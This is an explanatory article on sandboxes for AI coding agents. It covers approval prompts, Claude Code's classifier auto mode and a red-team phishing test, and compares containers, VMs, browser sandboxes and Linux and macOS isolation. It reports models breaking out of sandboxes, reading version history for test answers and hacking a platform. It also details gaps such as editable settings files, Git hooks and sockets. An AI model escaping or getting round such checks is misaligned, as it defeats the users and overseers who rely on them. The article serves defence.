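# Runtime sandboxes for AI agents: how they enforce policy and how they differ from containers and virtual machines

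## Why an agent's actions need a limit outside the model

An agent sandbox limits which files, network destinations, passwords, keys and tools an AI agent can reach, and it enforces those limits whatever the model decides to do. An agent here means a language model that runs in a loop and acts by running commands and calling tools. The most common kind is the coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex or Cursor, which edits a software project and often runs directly on the developer's computer. Agent use grew quickly, from 31% of respondents in a 2025 Stack Overflow developer survey to 59% in a smaller follow-up in April 2026 (cited in Wu, Wermke and colleagues, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

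### One command, from the model to the kernel

Suppose a developer asks an agent to compile a project written in Rust. The model can only produce text, so it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (here the shell) and the command to run (here `cargo build`). The harness, the program that sends the model context and carries out its actions, may check the command against a list of rules and may ask the developer for approval. It then starts a shell, the shell starts `cargo`, and `cargo` starts the compiler and any build scripts from the project's dependencies. The harness passes the output back to the model, which produces the next tool call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and notes that one session can run to hundreds of rounds.

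The shell, `cargo`, the compiler and the scripts form a process tree, which is a process and all its descendants. None of them can access the disk or the network directly. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls files, processes, memory and devices, and a program must request these through system calls. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* defines the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Before opening a file, the kernel checks the requesting process's identity, which includes its user and group IDs. According to the Linux manual page *credentials(7)*, a new process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, and it keeps its real user and group IDs when it runs a different program.

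So a build script several levels down normally runs under the developer's account, and its system calls don't show that a language model chose the command. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can write. Zhong and colleagues warn about this using the example of `cargo build`. If one dependency is malicious, its build script can read the developer's SSH key (the private key that logs them in to other machines) and alter their shell configuration. The kernel allows this because the developer's account has permission to do it.

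A sandbox adds a restriction that the user's identity does not lift. Five terms are enough to describe most of them.

- The *boundary* is the mechanism that separates the agent's processes from the host, the machine they run on.
- The *policy* is the set of written rules about what the agent may reach across or inside the boundary, for instance "write only in the project folder".
- The *containment backend* is the technology that supplies the boundary. It can be a set of restrictions that the host's own kernel places on a process and all its children (a process sandbox), a program that answers most system calls itself (a user-space kernel), or a virtual machine with a kernel of its own.
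- The *trusted computing base* is all the code that must work correctly for the containment to hold. For a process sandbox this takes in the host kernel and the code that turns the policy into kernel rules, and a bug in either can undo a perfectly sensible policy.
- *Prompt injection* is text in the agent's input that steers it towards someone else's instructions.

### Three sources of harm

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from late May 2026, is the fullest public account by a developer of how it contains its own model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, praised it and complained that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products.

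Anthropic groups the risks by source. The first is the user, who may, through malice or carelessness, tell the agent to skip an annoying check or run a destructive command that they do not understand. The second is the model itself, which may take a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic has seen its Claude models break out of a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. It argues that better models do not simply reduce this risk, because they make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to block. The third source is outside attackers, who may use prompt injection, for example in a web page or a project's README file, or attack the software around the agent by conventional means.

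Zhong and colleagues offer the best count of what causes agents to misuse files. They collected 290 public reports dated February 2024 to March 2026 and labelled the causes, of which one report could have several. A wrong action by the model contributed to 130 reports, a failure to follow the user's instructions to 56, and prompt injection to 21. Ordinary error is therefore far more common than prompt injection in the public record, though the record surely undercounts theft, since users can't report a stolen key they never notice. Users also can't rely on the agent to warn them, because in 68% of the cases where the reports showed the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

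### What a model tends to do and what it can do

Some controls change what the model tends to do. Developers train it to refuse certain requests, write standing instructions into its context, and run classifiers (separate models that label text or actions as safe or unsafe). These controls can work very well, but an attacker who can keep trying is more likely to get past them. Anthropic reports that on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. With 100 attempts, each adapted to the results of earlier ones, the success rate rose to between 5% and 6%.

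Other controls, such as process sandboxes, virtual machines and egress control (limits on outbound network traffic), restrict what the agent can do. They do not depend on knowing why the agent is doing something. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whether the attempt was caused by a careless user, a model trying an unexpected approach or an attacker.

Placing the limit outside the model is not enough, though. Many harnesses compare the text of each command with a list of forbidden patterns, and in 52 of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found that such a filter had failed because it checked the command's wording and not its effect. An agent can delete a file in many ways, and a kernel rule on the file itself covers all of them.

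The same study also found reasons not to rely on a boundary. In 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks, the harm reached files outside the project. In the rest, it stayed inside the project, where the agent usually needs write access and a boundary offers little protection. In 41 reports, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work, for example because it blocked test suites and builds, and repeated offers to rerun the failed command without protection led users to turn the sandbox off.

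### Approval prompts

The oldest control on coding agents is to ask the user for approval. When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed approval to write, run shell commands or use the network. Anthropic's usage data then showed that users approved roughly 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so an approval rate that high does not prove that people have stopped reading. Better evidence comes from an experiment in the same August 2026 post. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share who refused fell from about 17% early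 in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, a pattern known as "approval fatigue". The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. Both facts are reasons for some caution about the exact percentage, but they less easily explain the decline over a session.

Independent research has found similar results. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said that they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, and the difference from the other respondents was not statistically significant. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those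 who did not (70% against 43%). The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, though respondents had little reason to exaggerate their carelessness.

Besides causing fatigue, approval prompts often give people too little information to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative design in use. The developer with the malicious dependency would see only `cargo build`, and even an attentive reader would approve it. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep work moving, so a harness should not treat it as a sign of growing trust.

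Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Some of their attention may have shifted from approving actions to monitoring the agent. However, users have to notice that something is going wrong before they can interrupt, and this gets harder with longer commands and more agents.

### An automatic approver

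If people approve nearly everything, a second model might review actions better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described in March 2026 how Claude Code's auto mode uses a classifier to make most of these decisions. Reads and edits inside the project go through without a check. For shell commands, web requests and most other actions, a fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to a slower second stage that reasons before it decides. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removes tool output, because injected instructions usually arrive there.

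| What Anthropic tested | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents: share wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions: share missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft: share missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

"Overeager" means that the agent was trying to help but did more than the user had authorised. The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, or about nine misses, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

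Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully. In its May account, it responded to the 17% figure by saying that the classifier is one layer of defence inside a sandbox and does not replace the sandbox.

Later tests gave mixed results. In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Outside assessments have been less favourable. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 128 scenarios, with requests of varying vagueness, in which auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions and 70.3% of those that reached the classifier. This summary is second-hand, and another model did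 most of the labelling. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that automated permission systems tested on the AmPermBench benchmark missed some overreach when prompts were deliberately ambiguous. The miss rate from one of these tests can't be applied to another, because it depends heavily on how clearly the user has said what is allowed.

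### When the user delivers the attack

An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 exposed a weakness that a better classifier might not fix. A researcher on the company's red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The email looked like an ordinary request from a colleague and the prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step told the agent to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt. Anthropic then repeated it 25 times, and Claude completed the theft in 24 of those runs.

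All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the 24 successes show how reliably that prompt worked and don't estimate how often phishing succeeds in general. The prompt worked because Anthropic's model-level defences check whether an action fits what the user wants. The user had typed the instruction, so the action fitted and a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of reach and egress control that blocks the transfer regardless of who asked for it.

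Since then, Anthropic has instructed the auto mode classifier never to approve sending secrets to outside parties, even at the user's request. The decision no longer depends on the user's intent, but the classifier must still recognise that an action would send secrets out.

### Fewer interruptions

Agent developers have mostly promoted sandboxes as a way to reduce approval fatigue. *Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. The company's sandbox confines processes with two existing tools, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that sandboxed agents at Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

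Both figures come from company telemetry and measure interruptions, not harm prevented. Interruptions fall almost by design, because the harness stops prompting for approval of commands that run inside the boundary. The figures show how much everyday work fits inside such a boundary. They are not comparable with each other, since one counts prompts and the other counts stops, in different products with different rules.

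The sandbox also has to be on to provide its safety benefit. Anthropic's documentation states that Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, while auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. A customer on these plans who changes no settings therefore gets the classifier without the sandbox that was supposed to surround it.

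## How an agent sandbox differs from a container, a virtual machine and a browser sandbox

Agent sandboxes reuse much of the machinery that containers, virtual machines and browser sandboxes use to limit what programs can reach. Those older tools were designed for other workloads, so anyone who runs an agent inside one still has many decisions to make about what the agent can access.

### What the older technologies were built for

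A container packages a service, such as a web server or a database, with the files and libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes an ordinary container as a process that shares the host's kernel. Linux namespaces give the process its own view of files, networks and other processes, and cgroups limit its memory and processor time. Docker, the best-known container software, also filters system calls. According to Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?*, the default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 Linux system calls, a general-purpose setting that is not closely tailored to any particular program. Someone who deploys a database knows what it does and can decide beforehand which folders and network ports it needs.

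A virtual machine separates whole systems. A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several guests, gives each guest virtual hardware on which it boots its own kernel. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a macOS sandbox for coding agents, notes that Amazon uses microVMs (virtual machines with few emulated devices) to run customers' code in two of its cloud services. To reach the host, a malicious program in the guest would have to break out through the software that supplies the virtual hardware. But the hypervisor does not distinguish between programs inside a guest, such as a test runner and a script that steals data.

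A browser sandbox has a narrower job, which is to confine parts of the browser itself, such as the renderer, the program that interprets untrusted code from web pages. *Sandbox*, the design document for Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, explains the Windows version. This version has a privileged *broker*, which is the main browser process, and restricted *targets*, which include the renderers. The developers assume that a target is already running malicious code. Windows records each process's identity and rights in an access token. The broker creates each renderer's token from the user's own but removes nearly every right. A renderer also can't start a child process. When a target needs a resource such as a file, it sends a request to the broker, which checks the request against the policy. The broker can then make the call for the target, make it with different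 parameters, or refuse.

This arrangement works because Chromium's developers also wrote the renderer and could design it around the broker. Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ* advises other developers to sandbox only code they fully control or fully understand. Third-party code may need unexpected temporary files, and an update can change its behaviour. A coding agent works mostly with third-party code, including compilers, package managers and test runners, and rewriting all of it to request each file through a broker is impractical.

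### What is different about an agent's work

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*, a process sandbox for Linux, base their threat model on five properties of agents that run on a developer's machine:

- **Untrusted code runs briefly and often.** An agent may install packages, run tests and execute small scripts dozens of times a minute. If each command has to wait a few hundred milliseconds for its own container to start, the user notices.
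- **The host is a developer's machine.** It also holds SSH keys and other projects, so the sandbox should deny access to the rest of the home directory by default. It should also work without administrator rights, which many developers can't use freely.
- **Network access is essential but dangerous.** The agent needs package registries, documentation and model providers, but a connection can also carry data out. Permission to use an address and port is often too broad, because one address can serve many different destinations.
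- **One task combines steps that deserve different levels of trust.** A step that reads a web page may take in injected instructions, while another step handles private data or sends messages. Wang and Zheng suggest separating such steps, so that the one exposed to untrusted content has no network access.
- **The model generates the agent's behaviour during the run.** Installing packages needs the network, for instance, while the tests that follow may not. The sandbox can observe when the test runner starts, but a fixed set of rules for the whole command can't express the change.

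Wang and Zheng wrote this list to motivate their own design, and some of it applies mainly to a sandbox that starts afresh for every command. A virtual machine that stays open for a whole session starts only once, and the agent can have administrator rights inside it without having them on the host. Wang and Zheng also assume that the host kernel is sound, and they still recommend a microVM for services that run hostile code from many customers. The last of the five properties is the most general because it holds wherever the agent runs.

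The table compares the four technologies. For containers and virtual machines it gives common practice, because operators can configure both in many ways.

| | Container | Virtual machine | Browser sandbox (Chromium) | Agent sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Usually one known service | Any system the guest can run | Known renderer, unknown page code | Commands that the model chooses as it works |
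| Shared with the host | The kernel and any mounted folders | Physical hardware, through the hypervisor, and any shared folders | The kernel and a channel to the broker | Usually the project folder, and often the kernel |
| Identity | An account chosen for the container, often root | Accounts inside the guest | The user's, with nearly all rights removed | The developer's in a process sandbox, otherwise a guest or service account |
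| Detail of the rules | Folders, ports and system calls | Disks, devices and networks | Almost total denial, with exceptions for particular files and other objects | Folders, domains, commands and sometimes individual web requests |
| Changes during a run | Rare | Rare | None | Common, at least for network rules |
| After a refusal | The program gets an error | The guest gets an error | The call fails | The model sees the error and may try another way, or the harness asks the user |

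Rules often have to change while an agent works, because nobody knew at the start which package registry or folder the task would require. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, applies a user's edits to the lists of permitted paths starting with the next sandboxed command. OpenShell, an open-source agent runtime from NVIDIA, locks its file and process rules when it creates a sandbox but can reload its network rules during the run. Chromium, by contrast, does not allow changes to a sandboxed process's rules once the process is running. If rules can be edited during a run, the policy itself needs protection from the agent.

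Refusals are also more common than in a browser. Chromium's designers assume that harmless code does not ask for resources it cannot have. An agent doing legitimate work is regularly refused, for example when a test writes to an unexpected folder, so the harness needs a way to handle refusals. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex falls back to its approval process when it needs to go beyond the sandbox boundary. Copilot coding agent adds a warning to the pull request if the firewall blocks a connection, according to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025). Claude Code may retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, unless the user has turned retries off. Most modes require approval from the user or a classifier first, but the retried command then runs with no sandbox restrictions, even if it only needed access to one more folder.

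### A policy on top of a boundary

The agent sandbox in the table's fourth column is usually a policy layer on top of an existing boundary, so the choice between a sandbox and a container is often a false one. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's own computer, has a sandbox mode that uses a Docker container with outbound network access disabled by default. Docker Sandboxes, Docker's product for agents, uses a microVM. Claude Code and Codex use process sandboxes on the developer's machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) calls products such as Docker Sandboxes "wrappers" because they place an existing agent inside a secure runtime. The alternative, adding security to the agent itself, is difficult and error-prone.

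The policy determines what the agent is allowed to do, and the boundary determines how hard the policy is to get around. Prasakis similarly separates restrictions on traffic between the sandbox and the host, which protect the developer's computer, from restrictions on traffic between the sandbox and the outside world, which protect the data in the sandbox and protect other people's systems from the agent.

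Data can still leave a strongly isolated sandbox if its rules are loose. The small project agents-sandbox runs agents in Docker containers. According to its documentation, *Isolation and Security*, the agent cannot reach the host's network and sees only the files the user has chosen to share, but it has full access to the internet. This protects the rest of the laptop but does little to protect the source code the agent is working on. A microVM does not remove the problem. Docker warns that the default allowlist in Docker Sandboxes includes broad entries such as `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services unrelated to AI. An agent could send data to one of them over a permitted connection, without attacking the hypervisor.

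Shared files create a similar gap. When Docker Sandboxes mounts the project folder directly, the agent can change Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically on events such as a commit. If the developer later uses Git on the host, the altered hook runs outside the virtual machine. Docker advises users to check hooks separately because changes to them do not appear in `git diff`. It also offers a mode in which the agent works on a private copy of the repository.

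If the boundary is weak, the agent or an attacker may be able to remove even tight rules. Pirch and colleagues examined four OpenClaw-type agents and found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. An attacker who takes over that code could then interfere with the check. Anthropic documents a similar problem in Claude Code. Users can turn off file isolation and keep a strict list of network domains, but a sandboxed command can then write to Claude Code's own settings file and widen its access on the next run. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic wrote that a sandbox needs both file and network isolation. Without network isolation, a compromised agent could send out SSH keys, and without file isolation it could tamper with the system to gain network access.

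Attackers can also get around tight rules by exploiting kernel bugs, which Chromium's developers say their sandbox cannot protect against. The University of Cambridge considers a microVM materially stronger than a container because an attacker must first break out of hardware-enforced virtualization. However, virtual machines do not provide security by themselves, according to Chromium's design document. The network controls around a sandbox can also have bugs. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to reach the internet and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

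### One task in each setup

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "fix the failing test and open a pull request". The agent has to read the project, run the tests, edit files and push a new branch to the Git server. The developer's SSH key can push to every branch, including the main one. In the container and the virtual machine, the developer has shared the repository and the key with the agent. The table shows what the agent could do under each default setup if it made a mistake or followed injected instructions.

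| Default setup | Read the key? | Send the repository to any host? | Push to the wrong branch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker container | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Virtual machine with internet access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Browser renderer | No | No | No, but it can't run the tests either |
| Claude Code with its sandbox on | Yes, unless a rule denies access | No, new domains need approval | Yes, once the Git server has approval |
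| Codex in its default mode | Yes, unless the user denies access | No, network access is off | Only after approval |
| Docker Sandboxes | Not if the key is outside the shared folders | No, only to allowed destinations | Yes, if the Git server is allowed and the agent has credentials |

The container and the virtual machine both protect the rest of the developer's home directory by hiding it, but the agent can still read the key because the developer deliberately shared it. With ordinary network settings, both also let the agent connect to any host. The virtual machine's separate kernel makes an escape harder but doesn't restrict what the agent does with the files and connections it already has.

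A browser renderer is safe here because it can do almost nothing. It cannot open the repository or start a test runner. A page can send data to other sites through the browser, but it cannot send the repository because the renderer has no access to it. To make the renderer useful for the task, someone would have to give it files, child processes and a Git connection, and would then still need to write an agent policy.

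Claude Code's sandbox does not hide the key by default. According to Anthropic, commands can write only to a few directories but can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. Until the user adds a rule to make SSH keys unreadable, it is mainly the network rules that keep the key from leaving the computer. Codex also needs an explicit rule to block reads of particular files, but its default mode keeps the network off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The final push therefore needs an approval or a change of settings.

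Docker Sandboxes can let an AI agent use an SSH key that it cannot read. Docker's *Default security posture* states that a sandbox has no credentials unless the user provides them. However, Docker's security overview adds that if the host is running an SSH agent (a helper program that holds keys and signs login requests, unrelated to AI agents), Docker Sandboxes forwards a connection to it into the virtual machine. The AI agent can then request signatures made with the private key. If the network policy allows the Git server, that may be enough to push to the main branch.

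None of these local sandboxes has a default rule about branches. A kernel, or a proxy that checks only the destination, cannot distinguish a push to the main branch from a push to any other. Claude Code users can require a prompt before every `git push`, but this brings back approval fatigue, though for a much rarer action. By contrast, Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com* explains that Copilot's hosted agent can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/` and can access only the repository it is working on. The agent also receives only the secrets added to its own environment, and GitHub's *Customize the firewall* confirms that a firewall limits its internet access by default. The branch rule is practical because GitHub runs both the agent and the service that stores the branches. Developers who use other agents can get part of the same protection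 by restricting who may push to the main branch on the Git server.

### Whether shared agents need a sandbox

Octopus Deploy, a company that makes software for deploying applications, argues that the services a shared agent uses should control its actions, much as a Git server can control branches. A shared agent is one that an organisation builds for a specific task and runs for many users. The company accepts that a sandbox benefits a local coding agent, which has broad access to files, commands and personal credentials. But it says that there is very little to contain in a shared agent's model, and that the tools acting for the model are typical web services that existing security policies can protect. It concludes that the word "sandbox" has little meaning for shared agents.

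Many agents don't need a sandbox. If an agent's only tool looks up the status of an order, the order service can check each request, and there is no shell or file system to isolate. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends calling the model without a sandbox when a workflow needs only a short response and no persistent workspace.

The argument is weaker when a tool can run code. Octopus Deploy's own examples include services from Amazon and Microsoft that run agents' code, and both do so in a sandbox. Developers can review the operations of an ordinary web service because they wrote them, but a code-running service executes whatever the model writes, so knowing that a caller has permission to use it is little help in predicting what it will do.

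Octopus Deploy also sells an agent of this kind, the Claude Agent Step, which runs Claude Code as part of an automated deployment on a server rather than a developer's laptop. The company's *Claude Agent Step security and compliance*, updated in July 2026, lists model error as the main threat, ahead of prompt injection and malicious people. The product runs the agent under a service account whose access the customer should limit. It also offers two sandbox modes that the operating system enforces. The deployment step fails if the chosen sandbox can't start or if a tool call is denied. A shared agent that can run commands evidently needs much the same protection as a local one, even in the view of the company that raised the objection.

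A second difficulty affects even narrow web tools. Access control checks whether the agent's account may perform an action, but an agent that follows injected instructions uses the same valid account. The University of Cambridge similarly notes that an agent can still misuse a service on its allowlist. The risk grows when tools are combined. One service may correctly let the agent read customer records and another may correctly let it send email, yet neither detects that the email contains the records. A sandbox around either tool would not supply a rule for the combination, so someone has to set one.

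An agent's ability to run arbitrary code and the tools it can combine therefore matter more than whether it is local or shared. Some deployment agents have to work on the server itself, for example to restart a service, so hiding the server from them would make them useless. For these agents, Octopus Deploy recommends a sandbox, a short list of tools and a server that belongs to a single environment. In its view, the most effective control a customer has is a dedicated machine that can reach only what the task requires.

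## Process sandboxes on Linux, macOS and Windows

A dedicated machine suits a deployment agent, but a coding agent usually has to work on the developer's laptop, with the developer's tools. Many makers of coding agents therefore use a process sandbox, which relies on the laptop's operating system. Linux has several mechanisms that developers must combine. macOS has a single mechanism, which Apple deprecated years ago. OpenAI found no suitable mechanism on Windows, so it built a sandbox from separate components.

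### Three Linux mechanisms

Namespaces change what a process can see. A process in its own mount namespace has a private directory tree and cannot open a file that has no path in that tree. Bubblewrap, a small open-source program run as `bwrap`, sets this up. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives a minimal example in its sandbox announcement: `bwrap --ro-bind / / -- echo hello`. The command creates a namespace, makes the computer's real files visible there as read-only, and runs `echo`. Without `--ro-bind / /`, the command would fail because the `echo` program would not exist inside the namespace.

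A PID namespace hides the host's processes, and a new network namespace starts with no connection to the outside. A user namespace has its own set of user IDs and lets an ordinary user create the other kinds of namespace. As a side effect, according to Cursor's *Terminal*, a command in Cursor's Linux sandbox appears to run as root, the administrator account, although it has no administrator rights on the host. Scripts that set file ownership can therefore pick the wrong user, so Cursor supplies the real user ID in an environment variable.

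Landlock restricts access to files without changing the process's view of the file system. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and the actions to keep allowing in each, then applies the list to itself. The kernel then refuses every other action of the kinds the list covers, even where the user's account would allow it. This needs no administrator rights. However, Landlock rules only grant access, and a grant on a folder covers everything beneath it. That is awkward for coding agents, which should be able to write to the project but usually not to every part of its `.git` folder.

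This helps to explain a change in Codex, whose Linux sandbox OpenAI first built on Landlock and seccomp. According to OpenAI's *Windows*, version 0.115 moved the sandbox to bubblewrap, which can mount a read-only folder inside a writable one. Users can still select Landlock as a fallback, but only for policies simple enough for the older sandbox model, according to the component's README file, OpenAI's *linux sandbox*. Policies with nested exceptions stay on bubblewrap.

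Cursor used Landlock and seccomp directly because no existing open-source tool supported `.cursorignore`, a file where users list what the agent should not see. Haugland explains that Cursor maps the workspace into an overlay file system, a layer on top of the real folder, and covers each ignored file with a copy that Landlock makes unreadable. Finding and remounting these files is the slowest part of Cursor's Linux sandbox.

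Seccomp limits which system calls a process can make. The process installs a filter, a small program in a format called BPF, and the kernel runs it on every system call. The filter can check the call's number and its numeric arguments. When a program opens a file, though, the argument is the memory address where the path is stored, and the filter can't follow it. Seccomp can therefore stop a process from creating a network socket, but it cannot by itself protect one particular file. (Seccomp user notification, a related feature, can hand the decision to a supervisor outside the sandbox.)

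Seccomp can also block Unix domain sockets, which file rules don't fully control. Programs on the same computer often communicate through these sockets. They appear as files, but a process can connect to one even when the sandbox makes the file read-only. A command that can reach Docker's socket can use Docker to start a container with access to the whole host. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists bubblewrap as a requirement on Linux but the seccomp filter as optional, so a sandbox can restrict files without blocking these sockets.

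### Launching a command on Linux

The mechanisms have to take effect in the right order. OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, an outside analysis of Codex's source code, and an earlier copy of OpenAI's README together give the sequence for a single command:

1. Codex starts a helper program as a child process, and the helper starts bubblewrap.
2. Bubblewrap creates new user and PID namespaces, plus a network namespace if the policy cuts off the network.
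3. It mounts the whole file system as read-only and then mounts the writable folders on top. Protected folders inside them, such as `.git` and `.codex`, become read-only again. If a protected folder does not exist yet, bubblewrap blocks its name so that the command cannot create it.
4. The helper runs a second time, now inside the namespaces, and sets a kernel flag called `no_new_privs`. After this, starting another program can't give the process more privileges than it already has.
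5. The helper installs the seccomp filter for network calls.
6. The helper calls `execve`, a system call that replaces it with the requested command, such as `cargo build`, in the same process.

Bubblewrap has to run before the flag is set because some installed copies are *setuid* programs, which run with the rights of the file's owner, usually root, and the flag would disable that. The filter has to come after the flag because the kernel does not accept a filter from an unprivileged process without it. All the restrictions are in place before `cargo` executes its first instruction.

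Zed never uses a setuid copy. Zed's *Sandboxing* explains that such a copy would run its set-up as root, with arguments the model had partly influenced.

When `cargo` starts a compiler or a build script, the kernel places the new process in the same namespaces, with the same filter and flag. Switching to a different program does not clear them. Child processes inherit Landlock rules in the same way. No system call removes a seccomp filter or a set of Landlock rules. A process may add more, but the kernel then enforces the old and new ones together. An early version of Codex relied on this inheritance by restricting one of its own threads and then starting the command from that thread.

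The malicious build script in the `cargo build` example runs several levels down the process tree. When it tries to alter the developer's shell configuration, the kernel returns an error because the file is read-only. The script can read the SSH key, because Codex leaves most files readable by default, but it can't send the key anywhere because it has no network connection.

### Kernel versions and disabled namespaces

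Landlock requires Linux 5.13 or later, according to a Codex guide on Mintlify. Cursor requires 6.2, the first kernel with Landlock's third version. Earlier versions of Landlock could not control truncation, so a confined process could empty a file it had no permission to write. This gap is a likely reason for Cursor's higher requirement, though Cursor doesn't give one.

Bubblewrap mainly requires that ordinary users can create user namespaces, which some distributions restrict. These namespaces give unprivileged programs access to kernel code that only root could otherwise reach, and attackers have exploited bugs in that code. According to Zed, Ubuntu 23.10 restricted them for security reasons through AppArmor, a part of the kernel that applies a separate security profile to each program.

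To restore it, OpenAI gives a command that lifts the AppArmor restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic supplies a profile that allows only `bwrap` to create namespaces and does not extend to the commands inside the sandbox. This takes a little more work but keeps Ubuntu's protection for everything else. Zed notes that Ubuntu 25.04 and later already include a suitable profile.

The products also behave differently when the sandbox can't start. Cursor asks for approval before it runs commands. Claude Code displays a warning and runs them unsandboxed, unless an administrator or user has set it to stop. Zed may also run a command without the sandbox and add a warning to the output. Codex includes its own helper for machines without bubblewrap, but the helper needs user namespaces too. OpenAI later added a start-up test that tries to create the namespaces and warns the user if it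 fails.

### macOS and Seatbelt

Seatbelt, the sandbox built into the macOS kernel, checks a process's operations against a profile. The harness generates the profile as text and passes it, followed by the command to run, to `sandbox-exec`, a program that comes with macOS. The restrictions apply to the command and all its descendant processes.

Cursor builds its profile while the agent is running, from the workspace's settings, the administrator's settings and the user's `.cursorignore`. Haugland published part of the profile in February 2026. It blocks writes to the project's Git hooks and Git configuration, to the editor's settings and to `.cursorignore` itself, so the agent cannot edit the list of files it isn't supposed to see. It exempts a few subfolders of `.cursor`, including the one for rules, which are standing instructions for the agent, so an agent that had followed injected instructions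 could save them there for later sessions. Cursor's current documentation describes the `.cursor` folder as protected regardless of the user's allowlist and mentions no exceptions.

Seatbelt checks a path when a process tries to use it, so Cursor does not have to find and cover ignored files in advance, as it does on Linux. Changing the policy only requires new profile text.

File and network rules are not sufficient on macOS either, because only a sandboxed command's descendants inherit its restrictions. The command could use a system service outside the sandbox to open a program that would not inherit them. Zed therefore allows contact only with a list of services that development tools need. It blocks the two that can launch processes, LaunchServices and launchd, as well as the clipboard and audio recording services.

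Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, meaning that Apple discourages new uses and may eventually remove it. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Zed depend on it anyway. Haugland explains that Cursor rejected App Sandbox, the mechanism for programs in Apple's App Store, because Cursor would have had to sign every program an agent might run. These would have included programs the agent had written or modified, which would then have inherited Apple's trust in Cursor. Cursor rejected containers because they would run only Linux programs, and virtual machines because they took too long to start and used too much memory.

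Google Chrome also uses Seatbelt, so Apple would break a very popular browser if it suddenly removed Seatbelt. That makes sudden removal less likely but doesn't rule it out. Teams that rely on a Seatbelt-based sandbox should test it after each macOS update, and they can't count on Apple to fix incompatibilities.

According to Anthropic, tools written in Go, such as `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform`, may fail under Seatbelt when they verify the certificates of secure connections. Anthropic's usual remedy is to run them outside the sandbox. These tools manage code repositories and cloud infrastructure, so they often hold some of the most powerful credentials on a developer's machine.

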